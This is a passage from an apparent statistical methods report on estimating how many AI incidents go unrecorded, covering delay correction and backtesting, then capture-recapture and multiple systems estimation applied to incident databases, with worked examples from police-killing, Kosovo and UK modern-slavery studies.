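| Q1 2024 | 40 | 80 | 60–104 | 84 | −5% |
| Q2 2024 | 46 | 92 | 70–118 | 88 | +5% |
| Q3 2024 | 52 | 104 | 81–131 | 107 | −3% |
| Q4 2024 | 55 | 110 | 86–138 | 104 | +6% |
| Q1 2025 | 74 | 148 | 119–181 | 112 | +32% |
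| Q2 2025 | 80 | 154 | 125–187 | 118 | +31% |
| Q3 2025 | 84 | 155 | 126–188 | 121 | +28% |

The intervals contained the later count in four of seven quarters. If they were accurate and the errors were independent, three or more misses in seven would happen about 0.4% of the time. The nowcast was too high three times in a row, so reports must have begun to arrive faster around the start of 2025. After that change, the correction was hardly better than none. For Q1 2025, the uncorrected count was 34% too low and the nowcast was 32% too high. Misses scattered above and below the later counts would instead have meant that the intervals were too narrow, which a model with more random variation would fix.

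Real backtests of the AIID will be short because the database launched publicly in November 2020. With a one-year cutoff, there are at most 20 quarters to test, and the earliest have too little history behind them. Accurate 95% intervals would miss the later count in three or more of 20 quarters about 8% of the time, so a few misses are weak evidence against them. Checking 50% intervals as well makes better use of the data. If accurate, they would contain the later count in about eight of 16 quarters, and in three or fewer only about 1% of the time.

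The test also lags by at least a year. In December 2026, the newest quarter an analyst can grade against a one-year cutoff is the third quarter of 2025, which predates all the 2026 disclosures. As a faster but partial check, the analyst can predict each quarter how many reports will arrive in the next three months about each earlier quarter, then compare the predictions with the arrivals. This would expose a change in delays within three months, although it can't test the estimates of final totals.

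An analyst could also backtest a correction on published yearly counts, but this gives only one test a year, and the counts may not contain real revisions. Our World in Data published the AIID's totals for 2012 to 2024 in April 2025, and its *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) extends them to 2025. The analyst would apply the correction to the 2024 total from the older version and compare the result with the newer version. Our World in Data warns that past figures may change, but both versions take their figures from Stanford's AI Index. The Index's 2025 and 2026 editions both give 233 incidents for 2024, and the 2026 edition adds a figure of 362 for 2025. The AIID was still adding a 2022 case in September 2026, so it almost certainly gained some 2024 cases between the two editions, and the Index probably carried its old figure forward.

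If so, the series is useless for backtesting but better than it looks for measuring growth. Each total would have been counted a few months after its year ended, so the 55% rise would compare two years at about the same stage of reporting. Reporting delay then cancels out as long as reports arrived equally fast in both years, and confirming that requires the dated copies.

### Letting the delay vary

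When a backtest fails because delays have changed, the simplest repair is to calculate the factors from recent quarters only. In the first example, 70% of the reports about the fourth quarter arrived early, and that quarter's count grew from 70 to 85 in the following three months, a factor of 1.21. Suppose the next quarter has 77 incidents on file when it ends, and its true total is 110. Pooling all quarters gives a first factor of 1.41 and an estimate of 145, which is 32% too high. Using only the latest factor for the first step gives 125, which is 13% too high. Some error remains because the factors for the later steps still come from old quarters.

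With a short window, each factor depends on few reports, so one unusual quarter can swing the estimate, and a backlog clearance would distort it more than it distorts a long average. An analyst can choose the window by running the backtest with lengths of, say, four, eight and twelve quarters and keeping the one with the smallest errors.

If the analyst knows when delays changed, the model can use the date. Abraham and colleagues list time-varying delays in AI incident data as future work and suggest two ways to model them. One lets the delay depend on outside facts, such as whether a reporting law was in force or how many editors were working. The other is a hierarchical model, which estimates separate delays for each period but pulls them towards a common average, so that a quarter with few reports doesn't produce an extreme correction factor. It also helps to model the time from the harm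 to the first article separately from the time between the article and the database entry. A new editor changes only the second delay, so the analyst can still use older data to estimate the first.

None of these models can help much in the quarter when the change occurs, because there is only one count to work with. In the first example, an analyst who knows that the database has a new editor can only give a range, from 100 incidents if 70% of reports now arrive early to 140 if half still do.

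A correction can also pass every backtest and still miss most incidents, because backtests compare it only with the database's own later count. If a database eventually records 400 of every 1,000 incidents, a nowcast that always predicts 400 has no error in the backtest, even though both numbers leave out the other 600. Anthropic's three intrusions could easily have gone unrecorded, since the two organisations it reached had not noticed them. If nobody had searched the transcripts, a list would have included none of the three, the nowcast would have been zero, and the backtest would have scored it as exactly right.

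## Estimating unrecorded incidents from two overlapping lists

A nowcast can only estimate how many incidents a list will eventually hold. If a second list covers the same kind of incident, an analyst can use the number of incidents on both lists to estimate how many are on neither. Biologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They net some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and net again a few days later. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

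*Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* explains that surveys seriously undercount rare and stigmatised groups, such as people who inject drugs, so health researchers often estimate the size of these groups from overlapping lists of people instead. Unrecorded AI incidents pose a similar problem, but the available lists are much less suited to this method.

### From overlap to total

Suppose list A holds 400 incidents, list B holds 300, and 120 are on both. The analyst can treat list B as a sample of all incidents and use it to find out what share list A catches. List A has 120 of B's 300 incidents, or 40%. If it has the same share of all incidents, then its 400 records are 40% of the total, and 1,000 incidents occurred. In general:

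**estimated total = (incidents on A × incidents on B) ÷ incidents on both**

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, named after Frederick Lincoln, who used it to count North American ducks, and C. G. J. Petersen, who marked plaice in Danish waters. The two lists together hold 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different incidents, so the estimate implies that about 420 are on neither list.

| | On list B | Not on list B |
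|---|---|---|
| **On list A** | 120 | 280 |
| **Not on list A** | 180 | 420 (estimated) |

The table gives the same estimate. Of the incidents on list A, 120 are also on list B and 280 are not. Applying that ratio to the 180 incidents found only on B gives 180 × 280 ÷ 120 = 420 incidents missing from both lists.

The formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. In 1951 Douglas Chapman proposed adding one to each of the three counts and then subtracting one from the result. For the example, this gives (401 × 301 ÷ 121) − 1, or 997, so the correction hardly matters. It matters more for rare harms. If one list has 12 incidents, the other has 10, and they share one, Lincoln-Petersen gives 120 and Chapman gives 71. One more shared incident would cut Chapman's figure to 47, so estimates from such small lists are unreliable with either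 formula.

The variance of Chapman's estimate is (401 × 301 × 280 × 180) ÷ (121² × 122), or about 3,406. The standard error is the square root of this, 58, and the usual 95% interval is 997 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 880 to 1,110. When the overlap is small, the lower end of this interval can fall below the number of incidents already on file, even though the true total cannot. A better interval applies the uncertainty only to the estimated 417 unseen incidents. Dividing and multiplying 417 by exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + 3,406 ÷ 417²)), or 1.31, and then adding the 580 known incidents gives an interval of about 900 to 1,130.

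This interval accounts only for chance variation in the size of the overlap. The estimate also assumes that both lists draw on one fixed population, that the analyst matches their records perfectly, that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other, and that every incident has the same chance of capture. Two lists can't test any of these assumptions, because the calculation uses all three counts they provide (120, 280 and 180) to estimate three unknowns, the total and each list's reporting share. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that testing whether lists depend on each other always requires at least one more source.

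### Scope, dates and missed matches

Biologists call a population closed if no animal enters or leaves it between the two catches. Human populations can violate the assumption of closure too. *Novel Approaches for Estimating Female Sex Worker Population Size* describes a study in South Sudan that planned to hold its two counts close together. Logistical problems and then armed conflict prevented this, so women could have moved in or out between the counts.

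The set of incidents that happened in 2024 is fixed, so for AI incidents the closed-population assumption mostly fails when the two lists differ in scope. Suppose 60 of the 300 incidents on list B are controversies in which nobody established a harm, and list A's rules exclude such cases. These 60 can't match anything on list A, so they increase list B's total without adding to the overlap. Removing them lowers the estimate from 1,000 to 400 × 240 ÷ 120 = 800.

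Lists that cover different periods cause the same kind of error. For example, if 1,000 incidents happen every year, list A records 40% of those from 2024 and 2025, and list B records 30% of those from 2025 and 2026, then A has 800 incidents, B has 600, and 120 are on both. The estimate is 4,000 incidents, but only 3,000 happened over the three years, and only 1,000 in 2025, the year both lists cover.

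Missed matches also make the estimate too high. If the analyst finds only 96 of the 120 true matches, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 400 × 300 ÷ 96 = 1,250. False matches lower the estimate. Adding 12 false matches to the 120 true ones would reduce it to 400 × 300 ÷ 132 ≈ 909. Dates can cause missed matches if the analyst selects a year from each list before linking, because an event dated December 2024 in one list and January 2025 in the other would be in only one of the selections. Linking the full lists before selecting the period is safer.

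An audit of the links can correct the estimate: multiply it by the number of joined pairs and divide by the true number of matches. In the invented audit described earlier, with 500 joined pairs and about 590 true matches, the uncorrected estimate would be 18% too high. The number of matches among pairs that the linkage never compared is uncertain, so the overestimate could be anywhere from 8% to 64%.

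Health studies also have trouble matching records, even though they can match people by name. In *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age*, a study in Sierra Leone, ages and spellings varied so much between sources that the researchers added an estimate that assumed a missed-match rate of 0.5, a figure they called arbitrary. If half of all true matches go missing, the estimate doubles. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* compared police and hospital records of road deaths and found that the choice of matching criteria changed the result far more than unequal chances of capture did.

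### Lists that feed each other

The independence assumption is that incidents on list A are as likely as other incidents to be on list B. The odds ratio measures how far this is from true. It is the odds of being on B for an incident on A, divided by the odds for an incident not on A. An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. Otherwise, the estimate of unseen incidents that assumes independence has to be multiplied by the true odds ratio.

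| Odds ratio | Unseen incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 210 | 790 |
| 1 (independent lists) | 420 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,260 | 1,840 |

All three rows use the same two lists. If being on one list makes an incident more likely to be on the other, the overlap is larger than it would be by chance and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 1,000 is too low. If it makes the incident less likely to be there, for example because volunteers skip events that another database already covers, the estimate is too high.

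Referrals are a common cause of dependence between lists. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examines lists that refer people to each other, as when a court sends drug users to a clinic, and calls the people referred "precaptured". A biologist would produce the same effect by adding some fish from the first catch directly to the second. This increases the overlap, but the added fish give no information about how many are in the lake.

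Their main example uses records of people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10. The records came from drug treatment services, arrests for possession and the probation service. Lincoln-Petersen estimates calculated from the published counts for each pair of lists give three very different totals.

| Pair of lists | People on each | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and arrest | 173,673 and 9,831 | 4,991 | 342,000 |
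| Treatment and probation | 173,673 and 37,888 | 23,501 | 280,000 |
| Arrest and probation | 9,831 and 37,888 | 2,217 | 168,000 |

The last estimate must be too low, because the three lists together hold 192,551 different people. People arrested for possession may be put on probation for it, and people who commit one crime are more likely to commit another, so the overlap between the arrest and probation lists is far larger than chance would produce. The other two estimates are also unreliable. The police and the probation service both refer people to treatment, but people in treatment may be less likely to be arrested, so the errors could go in either direction.

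To show the size of the error, Jones and colleagues also simulated a population of exactly 200,000. Three lists, A, B and C, independently caught 40%, 10% and 20% of people. Then 20% of the people on A and 30% of the people on B were referred to C. The simulated counts from A and B give an estimate of 199,000, which is almost exactly right because no one was referred between those two lists. A and C give 151,000, and B and C give 118,000.

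Models that combine several lists don't automatically remove the problem. Four such models fitted the English data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. The highest total would mean 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used heroin or crack, which experts consider infeasible. Jones and colleagues advise choosing lists that aren't related in such complicated ways. Where that is impossible, they suggest recording who referred each case and when it entered each list, so that the analyst can remove the probable precaptures before making an estimate.

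### Incidents that every list tends to miss

Two lists can be dependent even if the people compiling each one have never heard of the other. Suppose 2,000 incidents occur. Of these, 200 are visible, such as crashes in city streets, and each list has an 80% chance of recording any one of them. The other 1,800 are obscure, such as wrongful refusals of benefits, and each list has a 2% chance of recording any one of them.

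| Incidents | True number | On each list | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 200 | 160 | 128 | 200 |
| Obscure | 1,800 | 36 | 0.72 | 1,800 |
| All together | 2,000 | 196 | 128.72 | 298 |

The lists are independent within each group, and estimating each group separately gives the right answer. Pooling the groups gives an estimate of about 300, because nearly all the incidents on both lists are visible ones, which makes each list look about 66% complete. The two lists hold 263 different incidents, so the pooled estimate adds only 35 and misses 1,700. This difference in capture rates between groups, called capture heterogeneity, has the same effect as an odds ratio of about 49 between the lists.

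The estimate is biased when some incidents are more likely to be recorded than others. If both lists tend to include the same incidents, the estimate is too low and can be treated as a minimum. If they tend to include different ones, it can be much too high. For example, if there are two groups of 1,000 incidents, the press might record 60% of the first and 10% of the second, while a regulator records 10% of the first and 60% of the second. Each list then holds 700 incidents, with 120 on both, and the estimate is 4,083, about twice the true total of 2,000.

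Only one of the two lists needs to be equally likely to include every incident. If a random audit caught 10% of both the visible and the obscure incidents, it would list 200 of the 2,000. On average, 19.6 of those would also be among the 196 on the other list, giving an estimate of 196 × 200 ÷ 19.6 = 2,000. A news database can't sample incidents at random like this.

An imperfect estimate may still be better than none. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* tested several estimators on simulated disease data and found that none was unbiased in every scenario, but almost all came closer to the truth than a count of the unique cases on file. In the example above, the estimate of 298 is closer to the true total of 2,000 than the count of 263 is, but neither figure should be used to set policy.

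### A setting that suits the method

*Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) used capture-recapture to estimate how many people American police killed in 2015. One list was The Guardian's *The Counted*, which drew on press coverage, as AI incident databases do, and on tips from readers. The other came from death certificates, which the US government turns into national mortality statistics by assigning each cause of death a code, including one for deaths at the hands of law enforcement.

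*The Counted* listed 1,146 deaths. Feldman and colleagues first removed 60 that did not fit the official definition, including 27 in which a vehicle struck someone and six domestic killings by officers. If they had kept the 60, and none had been on the official list, the estimate would have been about 5% higher.

They then searched the national death records for each remaining person by name and approximate year of birth, checked the date and state of death, and found 991 of 1,086 people. They assumed that the other 95 had received the police code as often as the people they found, so they added 43 of them to the overlap. Treating all 95 as missing from the official list would have raised the estimate from 1,166 to about 1,280, so the treatment of failed searches affected the estimate more than chance did.

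| Recorded by | Deaths |
|---|---|
| *The Counted* only | 599 |
| Death certificates only | 36 |
| Both | 487 |
| Neither (estimated) | 44 |
| **Total** | **1,166** |

The 95% interval for the total was 1,153 to 1,184. *The Counted* had recorded about 93% of the deaths and the death certificates about 45%. Most of the deaths missing from the death-certificate count had certificates, but the coroner or medical examiner hadn't mentioned the police in the cause of death, so the death received a different code, most often assault. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* points to a possible conflict of interest, since the state responsible for the violence is also responsible for reporting it.

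The lists were probably not independent, because both reporters and coroners often rely on the police for information. Feldman and colleagues therefore repeated the estimate using the strongest dependence that an earlier project had found between two lists of killings, in Syria. It was 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, an odds ratio of about 2.5. The total rose only from 1,166 to 1,233, because the odds ratio multiplies only the deaths missing from both lists, which were originally estimated at 44. In the example of lists with 400 and 300 incidents, the same odds ratio would raise the total from 1,000 to about 1,640.

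The method worked mainly because *The Counted* had high coverage. It also helped that every death should leave a certificate whether or not a reporter hears of it, so each person had some chance of being on either list. The narrow definition and the fixed year and country helped too, and names and dates made matching feasible. Because the harm was so severe, few cases could go unnoticed the way a wrongful benefit refusal can.

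Some heterogeneity remained, since death certificates missed 53% of the matched deaths from firearms and 86% of the others, such as those after Taser use. If reporters also missed non-firearm deaths more often, the estimate of 44 is too low. Feldman and colleagues could not check this because they had no details of the deaths that *The Counted* missed, though they suspected that some were rural. An earlier estimate by Lum and Ball, which used Justice Department data, was different, averaging 1,250 deaths a year according to Feldman and colleagues' *Correction* (2017).

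### The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI incidents. The public-health approach of Abraham and colleagues corrects for reporting delay, exposure and media attention, but does not estimate unrecorded incidents.

Researchers who combine incident databases also tend to discard the count of incidents that the databases share, which the method needs. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents that involved children: 1,143 from the OECD's AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database (AIID). They excluded duplicates, so these totals don't show how many incidents any two databases shared. The merged total that Allmendinger and colleagues give for the AIID and AIAAIC doesn't show the overlap either.

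The AIID and AIAAIC are the natural pair to try, because human editors run both and try to give each event one record. May, Krüger and Leich (2024), in *SoK*, downloaded 632 entries from the AIID and 1,294 from AIAAIC in January 2024, and observed that the AIID's entries were largely in AIAAIC too. If "largely" meant 80%, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be 1,294 ÷ 0.8, or about 1,620 incidents in the history of AI, and the two databases together would have held 88% of them. That total is too low to be credible. If only one in 500 of the 2.4 million mishandled chatbot conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2024 led to an injury, there would have been 4,800 incidents in that year alone.

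The sizes of the lists are also uncertain. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) counted 657 incidents in the AIID and 905 in AIAAIC in May 2024. Four months earlier, May and colleagues had found 1,294 entries in AIAAIC. The two AIAAIC counts probably differ because the teams counted different entries as incidents, since AIAAIC also records controversies. If 80% of the AIID's incidents were also among the 905, the estimated total would fall to about 1,130.

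The more serious problem is that both databases rely on the press. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 incidents occur and the press covers 200. The AIID picks up 60% of those 200 and AIAAIC picks up 70%, independently of each other. The lists hold 120 and 140 incidents and share 84, so the estimate is 120 × 140 ÷ 84 = 200. This matches the number of incidents the press covered but omits the other 800, which had no chance of being on either list. Even with careful matching, capture-recapture with these two databases can at best estimate the number of incidents the press covered.

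Referrals from one database to another lower the estimate further. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents, or 4%. Other links between databases are harder to trace. For example, Allmendinger and colleagues joined records by shared AIID numbers, but a record in another database can include an AIID number only if someone had looked at the AIID.

An analyst can test how much referrals from AIAAIC to the AIID affect the estimate by removing incidents suspected of entering the AIID that way. Suppose the AIID's 657 incidents and AIAAIC's 905 had 300 in common, which gives an estimated total of 1,982. Removing the 25 known referrals from both the AIID's total and the overlap raises the estimate by 5%, to 632 × 905 ÷ 275, or 2,080. But anonymous contributors submitted another 15% of the AIID's incidents, and any contributor could have found a story in AIAAIC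 and submitted it under their own name. If 100 of the 300 shared incidents had entered the AIID through AIAAIC, the estimate would be 557 × 905 ÷ 200, or 2,520. That is an upper limit for this correction, because AIID contributors would have found some of the 100 without AIAAIC.

### Why splitting the data helps only in part

The standard remedy for heterogeneity is to divide the incidents into groups with similar chances of capture, estimate each group's total separately and add the results. The road-death study did this by sex, type of road user, and the number of victims and vehicles in each crash. For AI incidents, the obvious divisions are type of harm and country.

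This would work perfectly in the example of 200 visible and 1,800 obscure incidents if records were labeled by visibility, but they aren't, and the type of harm is only a rough substitute. Suppose crashes account for 160 of the visible incidents and 200 of the obscure ones, perhaps minor collisions in small towns. Other harms account for the remaining 40 visible and 1,600 obscure incidents. Estimating each type separately gives 170 crashes and 156 other harms, or 326 in all. That is slightly better than the earlier estimate of 298, but still far below the true total of 2,000.

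The chance of capture varies even within narrow groups of incidents. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who talked to a chatbot for several months and then died by suicide. The death had a date, received news coverage and was recorded. Another child might become just as dependent on a chatbot and suffer for years without any single event that a reporter could write about. Both cases belong in the group "harm to children from companion chatbots", but only the death has much chance of reaching either list.

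Dividing incidents by country takes extra work and leaves few shared incidents in each group. Agarwal and Nene found that the two databases had only six fields in common and that the AIID had none for country, so an analyst would have to add the country to each AIID record. With 120 shared incidents spread over eight types of harm and ten countries, each group would have an average of 1.5, and many would have none.

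Chapman's formula still gives an estimate for such groups, but it tends to be too low. For the 1,800 obscure incidents in the earlier example, each list would hold about 36. About half the time the lists would have no incidents in common, and the estimate would be 1,368. About a third of the time they would have one in common, and the estimate would be 684. The average estimate over all possible overlaps is a little over half the true number.

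An analyst who uses these databases anyway should call the result an estimate of press-covered incidents and give a range for dependence between the lists as well as one for chance. If lists of 400 and 300 incidents share 120, chance alone gives a range of about 900 to 1,130 total incidents, while odds ratios from 1 (independent lists) to 3 give 1,000 to 1,840. Odds ratios below 1 are unlikely because both databases rely on the press.

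Injuries from robotaxis come closest to the conditions of the police study. A serious injury normally leads to a hospital record whether or not a journalist or the company reports the crash, and the time and place of the crash make it practical to match records between lists. Hospital staff may not write down that the car had no driver, just as coroners often didn't mention the police. If staff omit this equally often for crashes that the company reported and crashes that it didn't, the omissions shorten the hospital list and widen the interval but don't bias the estimated total.

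## Using three or more lists

With two lists, an analyst has to assume how strongly being on one affects an incident's chance of being on the other. A third list lets the analyst estimate part of that dependence. Human rights researchers call this approach multiple systems estimation and use it to count victims of war and trafficking. The table below uses invented figures for three lists of AI incidents.

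| Recorded on | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 40 |
| A and B only | 60 |
| A and C only | 50 |
| B and C only | 30 |
| A only | 250 |
| B only | 150 |
| C only | 120 |
| No list | unknown |

A holds 400 incidents, B holds 280 and C holds 240, and together they hold 700 different ones. The two-list formula gives a total of 1,120 for A and B, 1,067 for A and C, and 960 for B and C. All three totals are likely to be too low, even though they agree quite well. Of the 100 incidents on both A and B, 40% are also on C, compared with 17% of those on only one of the two. Some incidents must therefore be easier to record than others, or being on one list must make an incident more likely to be added to another.

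List C also shows how strong the dependence is, because its 240 incidents are a group in which the analyst can see everything, including the incidents that A and B both missed. Within that group, 40 incidents are on both A and B, 50 are on A alone, 30 are on B alone and 120 are on neither. The odds ratio between A and B is therefore (40 × 120) ÷ (50 × 30), or 3.2. If the odds ratio is also 3.2 among incidents that are not on C, then 60 × unseen ÷ (250 × 150) = 3.2, which gives 2,000 unseen incidents and 2,700 in all. In general:

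**unseen = (on all three × A only × B only × C only) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)**

The estimate of unseen incidents depends heavily on the smallest counts. If 30 incidents were on all three lists instead of 40, it would fall to 1,500. The 95% interval, which accounts only for chance, is about 1,030 to 3,880 unseen incidents.

The effect of linkage errors is also harder to predict than with two lists, where a missed match always raises the estimate. If the linkage fails to connect the C record to the other two for ten of the 40 incidents on all three lists, the estimate of unseen incidents falls to about 1,390. If it instead fails to match the A and B records for ten of the 60 incidents on only those two lists, the estimate rises to about 2,660.

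### The log-linear model

Statisticians usually write this calculation as a log-linear model, which extends to any number of lists. Let *a* be 1 for incidents on list A and 0 for the rest, and define *b* and *c* in the same way. The model for the expected number of incidents with each pattern is:

**log(expected count) = μ + α₁a + α₂b + α₃c + β₁₂ab + β₁₃ac + β₂₃bc + γabc**

For incidents on no list, *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero, so only μ remains and the expected number of unseen incidents is e^μ. The α terms reflect the size of each list. Each β term is a two-way interaction that measures the dependence between a pair of lists, and e^β is the odds ratio for that pair among incidents missing from the third. The three-way interaction, γ, measures whether the odds ratio between A and B differs between incidents on C and those not on C.

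The model has eight unknowns and the table has only seven counts, so the analyst must fix one unknown in advance, usually by setting γ = 0, which gives the formula above. In the example, e^μ is 2,000, and the odds ratios are 3.2 for A and B and 3.33 for each of the other pairs.

Analysts often also drop some β terms, because a model with fewer terms gives a narrower interval. If the analyst assumed that C was independent of both A and B, the estimate would fall from 2,700 to 1,160. The 40% and 17% shares rule out that assumption here. If the lists shared only a handful of incidents, an analyst could easily miss the dependence, drop the terms and report a wrong total with a narrow interval.

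### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a more cautious calculation in the 1980s. It gives a minimum number of unseen incidents, based on how many incidents appear on exactly one list and exactly two. For three lists:

**unseen ≥ (seen once)² ÷ (3 × seen twice)**

In the example, 250 + 150 + 120 = 520 incidents appear once and 60 + 50 + 30 = 140 appear twice. The lower bound on unseen incidents is 520² ÷ 420, or about 644. Adding the 700 recorded incidents gives a total of at least 1,344. The formula for unseen incidents doesn't use the 40 incidents on all three lists, since these are probably the least like the ones that nobody recorded.

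The bound holds even when some incidents are much easier to record than others, and the analyst doesn't need to know how many are easy or hard. But it assumes that, for any given incident, each list is equally likely to record it and no list influences another. If volunteers skip events that another database already covers, too few incidents appear twice and the bound can be too high.

The formula can also fail when the lists differ greatly in size. Suppose 1,000 equally visible incidents occur, and three independent lists record 60%, 10% and 10% of them. About 324 incidents are on no list, but the formula gives a minimum of 927 missing incidents. Lists of 400, 280 and 240 incidents are similar enough in size to keep this error under 5%.

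Neither method finds incidents that are nearly invisible to every list. In the earlier example of 200 visible and 1,800 obscure incidents, a third list with the same recording rates (80% and 2%) would change the estimates as follows:

| Method | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Two lists | 298 |
| Chao's lower bound, three lists | 368 |
| Log-linear formula, three lists | 691 |
| True total | 2,000 |

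The third list more than doubles the two-list estimate, but it still misses about two thirds of the incidents.

### Models for incidents that are hard to record

A latent-class model addresses this problem by assuming that incidents fall into hidden groups, such as visible and obscure, and that the lists are independent within each group. The model estimates each group's size, and each list's chance of recording that group's incidents, from the pattern of overlaps, so the analyst doesn't label the incidents. Three lists are too few for two groups, because the model then has eight unknowns (six recording rates, the groups' relative size and the total) and only seven counts. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) proves that the number of lists must be at least twice the number of groups, so two groups need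 four lists and three groups need six.

Adding lists does not necessarily reduce the bias in a log-linear model either. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, calculated the error when people vary smoothly in how likely they are to be recorded and about three quarters of them are on no list. With moderate variation, the estimate was about half the true total. The error fell considerably from two lists to three, but was almost the same with six lists as with three.

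Bayesian model averaging helps when an analyst does not know which β terms to keep. It fits many models, weights each by how well it explains the counts and by the analyst's prior assumptions, and combines their estimates. The resulting interval includes uncertainty about the choice of model. But if some models give 11,000 victims and others 25,000, the average may fall between them, at a value no single model supports.

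Covariate methods use details recorded about each case, such as its place, year and type of victim. The statisticians Manjari Das, Edward Kennedy and Nicholas Jewell developed one that assumes two lists are independent among cases with the same details. The analyst estimates the chance that at least one list recorded such a case, then counts each recorded case as one divided by that chance. If the lists record 40% and 30% of such cases, at least one of them records 58%, so each recorded case represents about 1.72 cases in total.

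Their estimator is "doubly robust", meaning that errors in its component estimates tend to multiply rather than add, so small errors mostly disappear. This protects against poor estimates of the recording rates, but not against missing details about the incidents. For AI incidents, an analyst could use the country, date and type of harm. It probably matters more whether the victim knew software was involved or was willing to talk to a reporter, but no database can record that for the incidents it missed.

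### Equal fits, different totals

No test on the recorded incidents can check the assumption that γ is zero, because it concerns incidents that nobody recorded. In the example, the odds ratio between A and B is 3.2 among incidents on C. The analyst can assume any odds ratio for the incidents not on C, and the model will still match all seven counts exactly.

| Odds ratio among incidents on C | Assumed odds ratio among the rest | Unseen | Total |
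|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1 | 625 | 1,325 |
| 3.2 | 1.6 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 3.2 | 3.2 | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| 3.2 | 6.4 | 4,000 | 4,700 |

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues call this choice the identifying assumption and illustrate its importance with killings in the 1999 Kosovo war. Four lists, three from interviews with refugees and one from exhumations, contained 4,400 different victims. Assuming that the four-way interaction was zero gave an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval of 5,304 to 28,579. Assuming instead that two of the interview lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent gave 9,691, with an interval of 8,074 to 11,308. Both models matched the 15 observed counts perfectly.

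Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues preferred the lower figure because they could defend its assumption. The two organisations had interviewed in similar areas, and neither had tried to include or exclude people who had spoken to the other. The lower figure is the two-list estimate, 1,528 × 685 ÷ 108, so the other two lists didn't affect it. The researchers also tested weaker versions of the assumption, and a modest dependence between the lists raised the estimate to 12,942. They advise publishing no estimate if no identifying assumption can be justified.

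Manrique-Vallier (2023), in *Discussion on "The central role of the identifying assumption"*, disagreed with that advice. The original 2002 analysis estimated Kosovo's total at 10,356, and the true total is now known to be 10,401. That analysis also assumed no four-way interaction, but it left out other terms too. Manrique-Vallier concluded that the estimate of 16,941 was poor because the model had too many terms for the data, and that an assumption can be useful even if nobody can explain it intuitively.

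He also simulated three lists with two hidden groups, a case in which the data can't determine the total. The true share of people on no list was 18.6%, but a share of 28.8% would have fit the data equally well. Even as the population grew, the model's estimates still spanned a range that included both values. If the true total were 1,000, the alternative would be about 1,140, and an analyst could still use a range that narrow.

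Manrique-Vallier's argument is strongest when the competing totals are close together, as they were in that simulation. Kosovo's known total is reassuring about one set of lists, but there is no known total for AI incidents against which to test the assumptions. Analysts can still publish a range, like the one in the table above, if they have some reason for choosing the odds ratios at each end.

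### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

These problems affected a disputed estimate of the number of trafficking victims in the UK. In 2013 the National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims. *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015) sorted them into six lists by the type of organisation that had reported them: local authorities, charities, police forces, other government bodies, the public and the agency itself. Only 252 people appeared on more than one list.

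Bales and colleagues started with a log-linear model that treated the lists as independent, then added two-way interactions one at a time until the next one was not statistically significant. They left out interactions among three or more lists. Combining the police and the agency into one list gave an estimate of 11,313 victims, with a 95% interval of 9,889 to 13,063. Five other versions, some omitting lists, gave estimates between 10,951 and 11,418. The government published the result as 10,000 to 13,000 victims. Bales and colleagues called their conclusions tentative and noted that unmatched records could make the estimate slightly too high.

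In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) objected that the interval did not account for using the data to select the model. Including all ten two-way interactions gave nearly the same estimate, 11,233, but an interval of 6,155 to 20,761. They also simulated 10,000 datasets from a similar model in which 8,432 victims were on no list. The stepwise method estimated an average of 12,193 unlisted victims, and only 39.1% of its 95% intervals contained the true number. When they included all ten interactions, 94.4% did.

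Their other objection was to leaving out three-way interactions. When they started with all the two-way and three-way terms and removed those that contributed least, they estimated 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485, which doesn't overlap the published one. They also pointed to two estimates for the Netherlands in 2014 whose intervals don't overlap. One was 17,812 victims, and the other was 7,840, from a model that added details such as age, gender and type of exploitation. They suggested that officials use the number of known victims to follow trends instead.

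Bales and others replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). According to Whitehead and colleagues, the reply defended the method as widely accepted and objected that the simulation should have set the four interactions that Bales and colleagues had left out to "no effect". The critics answered (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) that a sound method should work whichever interactions are real. They added that, for the UK data, one standard criterion for choosing between models favours the model that estimates 5,552 victims, while another favours the one that estimates 11,313.

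They did accept that a newer way of calculating intervals was promising. It resamples the data and reselects the model each time, giving an interval of 9,300 to 14,300 victims. In one simulation, 90% of such intervals contained the true number. But resampling can't correct for a three-way interaction that the analyst has assumed to be absent. The Office for National Statistics had already recommended, in March 2020, that nobody repeat the original method, partly because of problems with the statistical model and changes in the data sources.

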